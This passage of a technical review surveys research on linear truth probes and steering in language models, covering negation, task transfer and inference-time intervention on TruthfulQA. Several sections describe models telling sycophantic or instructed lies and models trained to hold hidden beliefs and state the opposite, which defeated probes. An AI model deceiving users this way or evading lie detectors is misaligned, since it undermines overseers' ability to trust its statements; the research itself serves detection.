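Here PD⁻ is the average for false statements without an intervention, PD⁺ is the average for true ones, and PD* is the average for false statements after adding the direction. Suppose the model normally averages −0.6 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, and the intervention raises the false ones to 0.42. Then

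NIE = (0.42 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85.

An NIE of 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The reverse test uses the same formula with true and false swapped.

The main results for directions trained on other kinds of text are as follows.

| Model | Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
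|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-13B | Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | Likely | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-70B | Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction had about twice the effect of the logistic regression direction or more, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. The gap in effect was narrower in the 70B model. The paper remarks near its end that the direction from cities and negations performed poorly at 70B, but this doesn't match the scores of 0.81 and 0.95.

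Makou and colleagues repeated the mass-mean intervention on Llama-2-13B and got 0.88 and 0.98, so the result is reproducible with the same model, statements and layers.

The earlier version of the study reports the same experiment for the first-generation LLaMA-13B:

| Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
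| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Likely | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely | Mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Adding the negated statements to the training data strengthened the effect in every comparison, as expected if adding them removes a feature other than truth from the direction.

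The intervention that scored 1.41 moved the model's average answer on true statements from 77% "TRUE" to 92% "FALSE". If the two labels take up nearly all the probability, PD fell from 0.54 to −0.84, a change of 1.38. Dividing this by 1.41 gives a normal gap of 0.98 between true and false statements, so the unedited model must have averaged about −0.44 on false statements, or 72% "FALSE". The edited model was therefore more confident in calling true statements false than the unedited model was in calling false statements false.

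### What the intervention supports

These results are much better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the direction. The direction came from sentences about cities, yet it changed the labels the model gave to sentences about Spanish words. The training sentences also contained no request for a label, so the probe can't simply have picked up an instruction to output "TRUE" from the prompt.

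The comparison between probes is less straightforward, because the scaling gives them pushes of different lengths. Each push is as long as the projection of the difference in means onto the probe's direction, which is the length needed to match the average true statement along that direction. If logistic regression finds a direction 60 degrees away from the difference in means, its push is half as long as the mass-mean push. Some of the mass-mean direction's advantage may come from this longer push. A fairer comparison would give both directions pushes of the same length or try several lengths for each.

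The total shift is also larger than the scaling suggests. Makou and colleagues computed the direction at layer 14 and added it at every layer from 8 to 14, following the original design. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the activation at layer 14 contains seven copies of the vector unless the layers in between remove some of what was added. An NIE near 1 therefore doesn't show that moving an activation by the normal distance between false and true statements is enough to change the label.

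The likely dataset further complicates the interpretation. Its mass-mean direction classifies truth poorly, yet it scores 0.70 and 0.54, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression trained on true and false statements. A direction can evidently change the model's labels even if it separates true statements from false ones poorly.

The choice of test statements may explain part of this. On Spanish translations, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a model that labeled each translation by how probable its text was would nearly always be right. Pushing the model towards "probable" would then have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Negated translations would distinguish the two, because the correlation there is −0.89. A truth direction should still move false negated translations towards "TRUE", but a direction for probable text shouldn't do so reliably.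 The higher scores for cities and negations suggest that the direction represents more than text probability, but they don't show how much more.

The test also covers only one narrow task, choosing between two labels after several examples. A model could use a feature for this task that it doesn't use when writing an essay. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different task, in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain changed the model's behavior more than a general truth direction did.

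Adding a direction shows how it can affect the output, but not whether the output depends on it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) therefore also removes a candidate direction from the activations of true statements and checks whether the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The paper covers several model families and finds sets of directions that affect the answer, which makes it doubtful that any one of them is the only truth direction.

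Finally, the NIE uses only the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", so it doesn't measure what else the push changes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for this by comparing an intervention's effect on correct tokens with its effect on random ones. A direction for truth should raise the probability of correct tokens more than that of random ones.

### Limits the authors list

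All the models in the study belong to the LLaMA family, so the results can't show that truth directions are common to language models in general. The earlier version covered only two models, both 13B. The published version widens the range of sizes by adding Llama-2-7B and 70B.

Marks and Tegmark also say they found a direction but no dependable threshold between true and false. Several thresholds fit many of their training sets equally well. Centering hides this problem when half the statements are true, because the boundary then falls near zero. Suppose true statements give a reading of 1 and false ones −1, and 90% of a new collection is true. The mean is 0.8, and subtracting it puts the true statements at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. A little noise would then put many true statements on the wrong side of zero. Someone checking a single sentence from a chatbot has no balanced collection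 to center.

The simplicity of the statements is the most important limit on interpreting the direction. Nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees that Beijing is in China, and anyone can look it up. The direction could therefore stand for "commonly believed", "uncontroversial" or "verifiable" instead of "true". Negated statements don't help, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. In the discussion of *how well do truth probes generalise*, Marks agreed that the negations can separate truth from probable text but not from what people think. Separating truth from what people think requires statements that many people get wrong and the model gets right.

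## How far a truth direction carries over

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words, but most of their texts were short, simple claims. If a model has a single truth direction, a probe for it should also work on negated sentences, answers to questions, arithmetic and lies. Later studies tested probes on all of these, and their results conflict, partly because the researchers probed different layers and set different standards for success.

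### Sentences containing "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes for language models in 2023. They collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not linear. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, at five layers of two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. It was fairly accurate on the unseen subject, which suggested that the models represent truth the same way across subjects.

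In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe on LLaMA-30B and got similar results. They then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy over three late layers.

| Test statements | No negations in training | Some negations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
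| Negated facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. For the last column, the probes were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

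The results in the last column are weaker evidence for this than they look. When the probe was tested on facts, its training data contained 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so it could ignore the 3% that were negated and still fit the rest well.

### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They give each statement a truth value τ, which is 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and a polarity p, which is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They then approximate its activation as

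a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same form on the same subject. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative. When the statement is negated, it points the opposite way. The product τ · p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P behaves like the feature for close association that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

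Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths g and s. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. After centering, its readings are

τ(g² + s²) for affirmative statements and τ(g² − s²) for negated ones.

The table works this out for a model in which the polarity-sensitive direction is longer and one in which the general direction is longer.

| Statement | τ | p | Reading if g = 1, s = 3 | Reading if g = 3, s = 1 |
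|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −8 | 8 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 8 | −8 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements equally well in both models, so testing it on more affirmative statements could not reveal the difference between them. In the model with the longer polarity-sensitive direction, the probe labels every true negated statement false and every false one true. If the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction were equally long, the probe would read 0 on every negated statement.

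Vicidomini's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this account. The axis that ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements. A general direction computed from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. Under the assumptions above, this means t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

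Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six subjects in affirmative and negated form. On a subject left out of the fitting, t_G classified both forms accurately, while t_P classified affirmative statements accurately but got almost all negated ones wrong. When the researchers added statements containing "and" or "or", they found no third direction of similar importance. Number comparisons varied along t_G but not t_P, as though the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

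These two directions don't contain everything that separates true from false. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other subjects. The model therefore has features that correlate with truth on only one subject. A probe trained on one subject is likely to use them, which is a reason to train on many subjects.

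They also built a classifier that reads t_G and adjusts its threshold for negated statements. On unseen subjects it was no better than logistic regression (94% against 95%). It did better on statements with "and" or "or" (75% against 70%), and much better on 104 replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios (95% against 79%). In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs.

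### A matter of the model or of the layer

Bao and colleagues blamed the language model, rather than the probe, for the failure on negations. For each of the same six subjects, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Subjects with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
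| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues concluded that only capable models represent truth consistently. Their standard for success is low, though, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would be nearly useless.

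They also probed each model at only one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on statements of that kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement correctly.

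Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive one faded. So the equal balance that Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 reflects one stage in the model's processing.

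This affects how to read Bao and colleagues' results, because they also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. At that layer the two directions are about equally strong, and a probe trained on affirmative statements should give readings near zero for negated ones. Small differences between subjects could decide whether the AUROC falls above or below 0.5. Their ranking of models may partly reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

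### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues next tested whether probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering. They took 50 questions per subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used 20 answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated itself. The probes did better than chance on both, and worked better when the prompt included solved examples. Their performance hardly changed when three of the five examples were wrong. On MMLU, the probes trained on simple statements even had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU questions.

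In a practical test, keeping only the TriviaQA answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. The reported percentages imply that this filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe carries over to TriviaQA but loses much of its accuracy.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models to answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether an answer was correct. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but much less well between those sets and questions on biology or mathematics.

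| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
| Layer | 12 of 32 | Last of 28 |
| Training data | Simple statements on six subjects | The model's own answers to one set of questions |
| Comparison | Chance | A probe trained on the test dataset |

Given these designs, the results contradict each other less than the conclusions do. A probe can beat chance and still fall far short of one trained for the task. A probe that predicts whether the model's own answer is correct may also depend on signs of uncertainty, which could differ between trivia questions and word problems.

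Azizian and colleagues attributed the poor transfer to the angles between the probes. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. More similar probes transferred better, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.59. They also fitted sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence, because several coordinates can carry the same feature and a sparse probe may pick any of them.

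*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even smaller cosines. Its three directions for correctness came from a science exam, the biology part of MMLU and a test of common misconceptions. In five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so values near 0.1 could still indicate some shared structure.

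### What comes before the statement

People rarely give a language model just one isolated sentence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested how preceding sentences affect a probe's output. They gave models a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and labeled it correct or incorrect. They then added an answer that the premise supported or contradicted, in this example about when New York has its shortest days.

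In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave supported answers an average probability of 0.75 after a premise labeled correct and 0.61 after one labeled incorrect. For contradicted answers, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. The probe's output therefore depends on the context as well as on what the model learned in training.

This could be sensible, since a premise may be evidence or may set up an imaginary scenario. An irrelevant premise should have no effect, so Schouten and colleagues calculated

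|p(answer after irrelevant premise) − p(answer alone)| / |p(answer after relevant premise) − p(answer alone)|.

The same probe scored 0.89 with premises made of random characters and 0.85 with unrelated sentences, so these moved its reading nearly as much as relevant premises did. A perfectly consistent probe would score 0. Including premises in the training data lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.56. Some of this improvement may have come from a stronger response to relevant premises, which increases the score's denominator.

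They also moved the premise's activation in Llama-2-13B backwards along a truth direction. The probe for that direction then gave supported answers a lower probability, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted answers a higher one. These probabilities came from the probe, not from the model's output. The position of one sentence along the direction therefore affects where the model places a later sentence.

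Even a neutral instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two probes were almost perpendicular, while probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned. Including a question also improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements when all the prompts included a question, but transferred weakly without one.

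### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues varied how hard statements were to check while keeping the subject the same. Their statements about the locations of cities ranged from single facts to ones that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They did the same for arithmetic with one, two or three operations. False sums were off by between 1 and 10, so the wrong answer was not obvious.

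Truth became decodable in early or middle layers for single facts, negations and pairs of facts, but only in much later layers for one-step arithmetic and counting over five cities. It also became decodable in early or middle layers for counting over two cities, probably because the model only has to check two separate facts.

A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but the first probe missed most of it. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

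Longer tasks also have longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. If a model can't work out a three-step sum while reading it, its activations don't contain the correct result for a probe to find.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a wider range of material, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five types of truth:

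- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (a valid inference from two premises)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They failed on two other datasets, which Ying and colleagues designed to separate a statement's truth from the user's expectations.

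One contains sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a short biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that as a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

In the dataset of expectation-inverted lies, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then follows the user's instructions, so the true statements are counted as the lies.

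Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets. This is puzzling for the inverted lies, whose labels are reversed. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on them, and one that tracked compliance with the user would score near 1, but these probes tracked neither. A probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

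von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar weakness with 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In that comparison, a probe can't succeed by recognizing the character.

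Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four types of ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't test that. In two Qwen models, the same change appeared only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily.

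Truth directions do not reliably carry over in more capable models either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two activation probes on 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models reasons to lie, the probes worked better on more capable models. The probes performed much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite.

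### Measuring whether two probes agree

The angle between two probes poorly predicts whether they will classify texts the same way. An activation from the 70B model has 8,192 coordinates, but most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions with little effect on their readings, because the activations barely vary there.

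Ying and colleagues therefore used a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

This is the correlation between the readings of probes u and v on the test data. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 0.1, and that they are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. The weighted cosine is

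(9 − 0.1) / (9 + 0.1) = 0.98,

and the two probes give almost the same readings.

The weighted cosine between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on the test dataset explained 98% of the variance in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although its ordinary cosine with the probe trained on empirical truth was close to zero.

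So perpendicular probes are not evidence of separate truth features. This undermines Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, but not their finding that many probes transferred poorly. The 98% figure is also less surprising because two probes with strongly correlated readings must rank the texts similarly. The comparison requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of text that nobody has labelled.

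### One shared feature or a sum of several

A probe can transfer poorly even when a general truth direction exists. In Vicidomini's experiment, the probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones that a general direction classified well, because it had mixed the general direction with a feature that reverses under negation. Sycophancy could be a similar case. Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their datasets performed well on every one, including both kinds of lie. They take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist.

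One direction does separate true from false in all of these datasets, but the model may have no feature that they share. Suppose it represents the truth of factual statements along (1, 0) and the honesty of its answers to users along (0, 1). A probe trained only on factual statements would do no better than chance on honesty. A probe trained on both could use the direction (1, 1), which gives 1 for every true statement and honest answer, and −1 for every false statement and lie. That direction would look general, although it is the sum of two unrelated features.

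Azizian and colleagues found some evidence of such sums. They added the weights of seven separately trained probes, and the resulting probe worked about as well as one trained on all seven tasks. Both performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes.

A more informative test is to train a probe on many kinds of text and leave one kind out. A probe that relies on a shared feature should still work on the missing kind, while one that sums unrelated features should fail. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their seven tasks, performance on the seventh dropped substantially. Even the best combination they found of the six tasks' separate probes, chosen using labels from the seventh task, did worse than a probe trained on that task. Six tasks may have been too few, since a 2024 study by Liu and others, cited by Ying and colleagues, got good transfer to new tasks after training on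 more than 40 datasets.

Some results are hard to explain without a shared feature. In Poulis and colleagues' tests without instructions, a probe trained only on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 across three kinds of statement about cities (affirmative, negated and joined by "and"), so it must have scored at least 0.88 on each. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-70B, the more probable negated statements tended to be false. If that also holds here, the probe was not just measuring how probable the text was, because such a probe would have scored poorly on negated statements.

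Even when a probe transfers well across datasets, the model may also have truth directions that apply more narrowly. Ying and colleagues looked for these by training a probe on all their datasets, removing its direction from the activations and repeating. They then removed directions shared by only some datasets. Probes trained after these removals could still separate true from false within a dataset, but most were close to chance on the others.

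In a separate test, Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to predict one type of truth. Probes for the other types remained accurate on their own data and still transferred to some types, but no longer to others. From these results, they propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, many of them shared by a few kinds of text. However, a language model wrote most of the statements for their truth types, so some narrow directions may reflect differences in how it words true and false statements.

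Their steering experiment on Llama-8B compared how specific and general directions affect the answers to factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. The outcome was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Adding a direction specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the probability of the wrong one more. The useful specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable.

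These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, so the edits mostly changed its confidence.

The comparison also favored the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and the test used factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues think the general direction is partly a mixture of factual truth and sycophancy, and suggest that it may be a sum that a probe can read but the model does not use. However, Marks and Tegmark's intervention shows that a direction can affect the output on subjects other than the one it came from, at least when the model is labeling statements.

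## Li et al.'s truthfulness probes and the gap between encoding and answering

Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed how Llama-2 labeled a finished statement. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues tried to change how a model answers questions. They also argued that LLaMA-7B encodes the truth about many questions that it answers falsely, and researchers have been testing this claim since.

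### One probe per attention head

Li and colleagues took their questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The questions have an average of 3.2 truthful answers and 4.1 false ones. The researchers paired each question with each of its answers, which gave them 5,918 pairs labeled true or false.

Li and colleagues probed each attention head separately, whereas most other researchers probe the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head produces a vector of 128 numbers, which the layer converts and adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues saved these vectors at the last token of every answer and fitted a logistic regression probe for each head, training on 80% of the question-answer pairs and testing on the other 20%.

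Many of these probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. A single probe that used all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

The 83.3% accuracy makes the probe look a little better than it is. Because more answers are false than true, a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The paper also describes splitting the question-answer pairs at random, rather than the questions, which would let a probe train on some answers to a question and be tested on others. *DePass* (2025) reports higher scores for newer models, with probes on the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models often exceeding 90% on TruthfulQA and CounterFact.

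### The steering formula

To steer the model, Li and colleagues add a fixed vector to the output of selected heads:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_l^h (Att_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + α · σ_l^h · θ_l^h).

- x_l is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and the sum runs over the layer's heads h.
- P_l^h converts the residual stream into the head's 128 dimensions, Att_l^h brings in information from other tokens, and Q_l^h converts the result back.
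- θ_l^h is the head's truth direction, with length 1. Only the K heads with the most accurate probes have one. For every other head, θ_l^h is zero and nothing changes.
- σ_l^h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.
- α is the strength of the push, in standard deviations.

Without the last term, this is the ordinary attention step. Li and colleagues tried many settings and chose K = 48 and α = 15. They changed fewer than 5% of the heads but shifted each one by 15 standard deviations, a large amount given that activations rarely stray more than two or three from their mean. They repeated the shift at every token the model generated. The added vector never changes, so anyone can build it into the model's weights, and steering then requires no extra computation.

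### Results on TruthfulQA

Two versions of GPT-3, fine-tuned for this purpose, classified each answer as true or not and as informative or not. The main score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model succeeded if it gave the truthful answer a higher probability than any false answer.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
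|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt and steered | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, steered | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% |

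Each method for LLaMA-7B used about 40 of the questions as training data. Steering helped, but less than a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some questions with good answers. Using both scored 1.9 points higher than the prompt alone.

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other researchers trained to follow instructions. Steering doubled Alpaca's score. However, Li and colleagues used half the questions to find the directions for Alpaca and Vicuna, so the gains aren't comparable with those for LLaMA-7B.

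Steering barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy, which rose only to 28.8% with directions based on half of the questions. If steering had generally raised the probability the model assigns to true answers, this accuracy should have risen more.

Li and colleagues then tried the same directions and settings on three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. All three tests measured only whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability, so they don't show whether its written answers would improve.

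### "I have no comment"

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. A model that always replied this way would get a perfect score for truth, so the main score also counts informativeness. As Li and colleagues increased α, LLaMA-7B gave this reply more often, and its main score rose at first and then fell.

The share of informative answers is the first column of the table divided by the second. Steering lowered it from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B and from 93% to 84% for Vicuna, so some of their gain in truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. For Alpaca it fell only from 99% to 98%, and nearly all the additional true answers were informative. The few-shot prompt did not lower the share.

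Declining to answer is sometimes right. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is "I have no comment", but the unsteered model made something up. They let the user choose the steering strength α, who can set it higher when a false answer would be worse than none.

### The best classifier was a weak steering direction

Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B and looked for the best strength for each one separately.

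| Direction | Best α | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% |

Pushing activations along the accurate probes' weights gained only 4.3 points, while pushing along the difference in means gained 11.8. In Marks and Tegmark's comparison, the logistic regression direction may have done worse because its push was shorter. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of every push, so a more likely cause here is the tilt that logistic regression adds to its direction to cancel unrelated features.

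The accurate probes were still useful for deciding where to steer. Li and colleagues' best score was 42.3% when they chose whole heads, 39.2% when they chose the same number of coordinates individually by the size of their probe weights, and 35.4% when they steered all the heads.

The difference in means does not always give the better steering direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared it with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detecting the behavior and the difference in means was better for steering it. The results were reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

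### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and that of LLaMA-7B's own answers. They take this as a sign that the model has information that doesn't appear in its answers. They don't show how they calculated the gap, which would be nearly 52 points if the model's accuracy were the 31.6% of its answers judged true.

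Either way, the two numbers measure performance on different tasks. The probe only has to accept or reject a finished answer, so guessing gets about half of them right. The model has to write an answer itself, and a random guess would almost never be correct. Similarly, many people who couldn't name the capital of Kazakhstan would recognize it on a list.

A fairer comparison has the probe and the model choose from the same list of answers. If the probe's readings follow normal distributions and its errors are independent, a probe with 83.3% accuracy should rank a true answer above four false ones about 77% of the time. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, made a similar comparison on five newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 50 questions and used it to choose among the answers to other TruthfulQA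 questions. The direction picked a correct answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. So the format alone doesn't explain the gap on TruthfulQA.

Some of the 83.3% accuracy of Li and colleagues' probe may come from the wording of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, without access to the question. It was right 68.9% of the time on a recent version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. Questions about misconceptions, for example, often call for a negative answer, and a probe could learn that without any information about the facts. Li and colleagues used a different set of answers, so this result doesn't show how much of their probe's accuracy comes from wording, but it means 50% is too low a baseline.

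The probability a model assigns to an answer is also a poor measure of what the model can express. TruthfulQA's false answers are things people often say, so a model may assign them high probability as text and still label them false when prompted to judge whether they are true.

Another objection is that the probe learned from thousands of labeled answers and the model from none. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) replies that the probe's training examples don't help the language model, since they don't change it. In that study, Qwen3.8 27B had to judge how strongly a speaker would stress each word. Even with 500 examples in its prompt, it only matched a baseline that gives each word its usual level of stress, while a probe on its activations found information beyond that. The reply is fair about the model's activations, but the examples do teach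 the probe what the task is and where to draw the line between the classes, so its lead over the model can come from either.

### Choosing among the model's own answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which of the models' own answers were wrong. They found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token to probe is the last token of "Hartford", not the last token of the sentence. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on sentences that test for gender bias, and on math problems.

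| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether it was right | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
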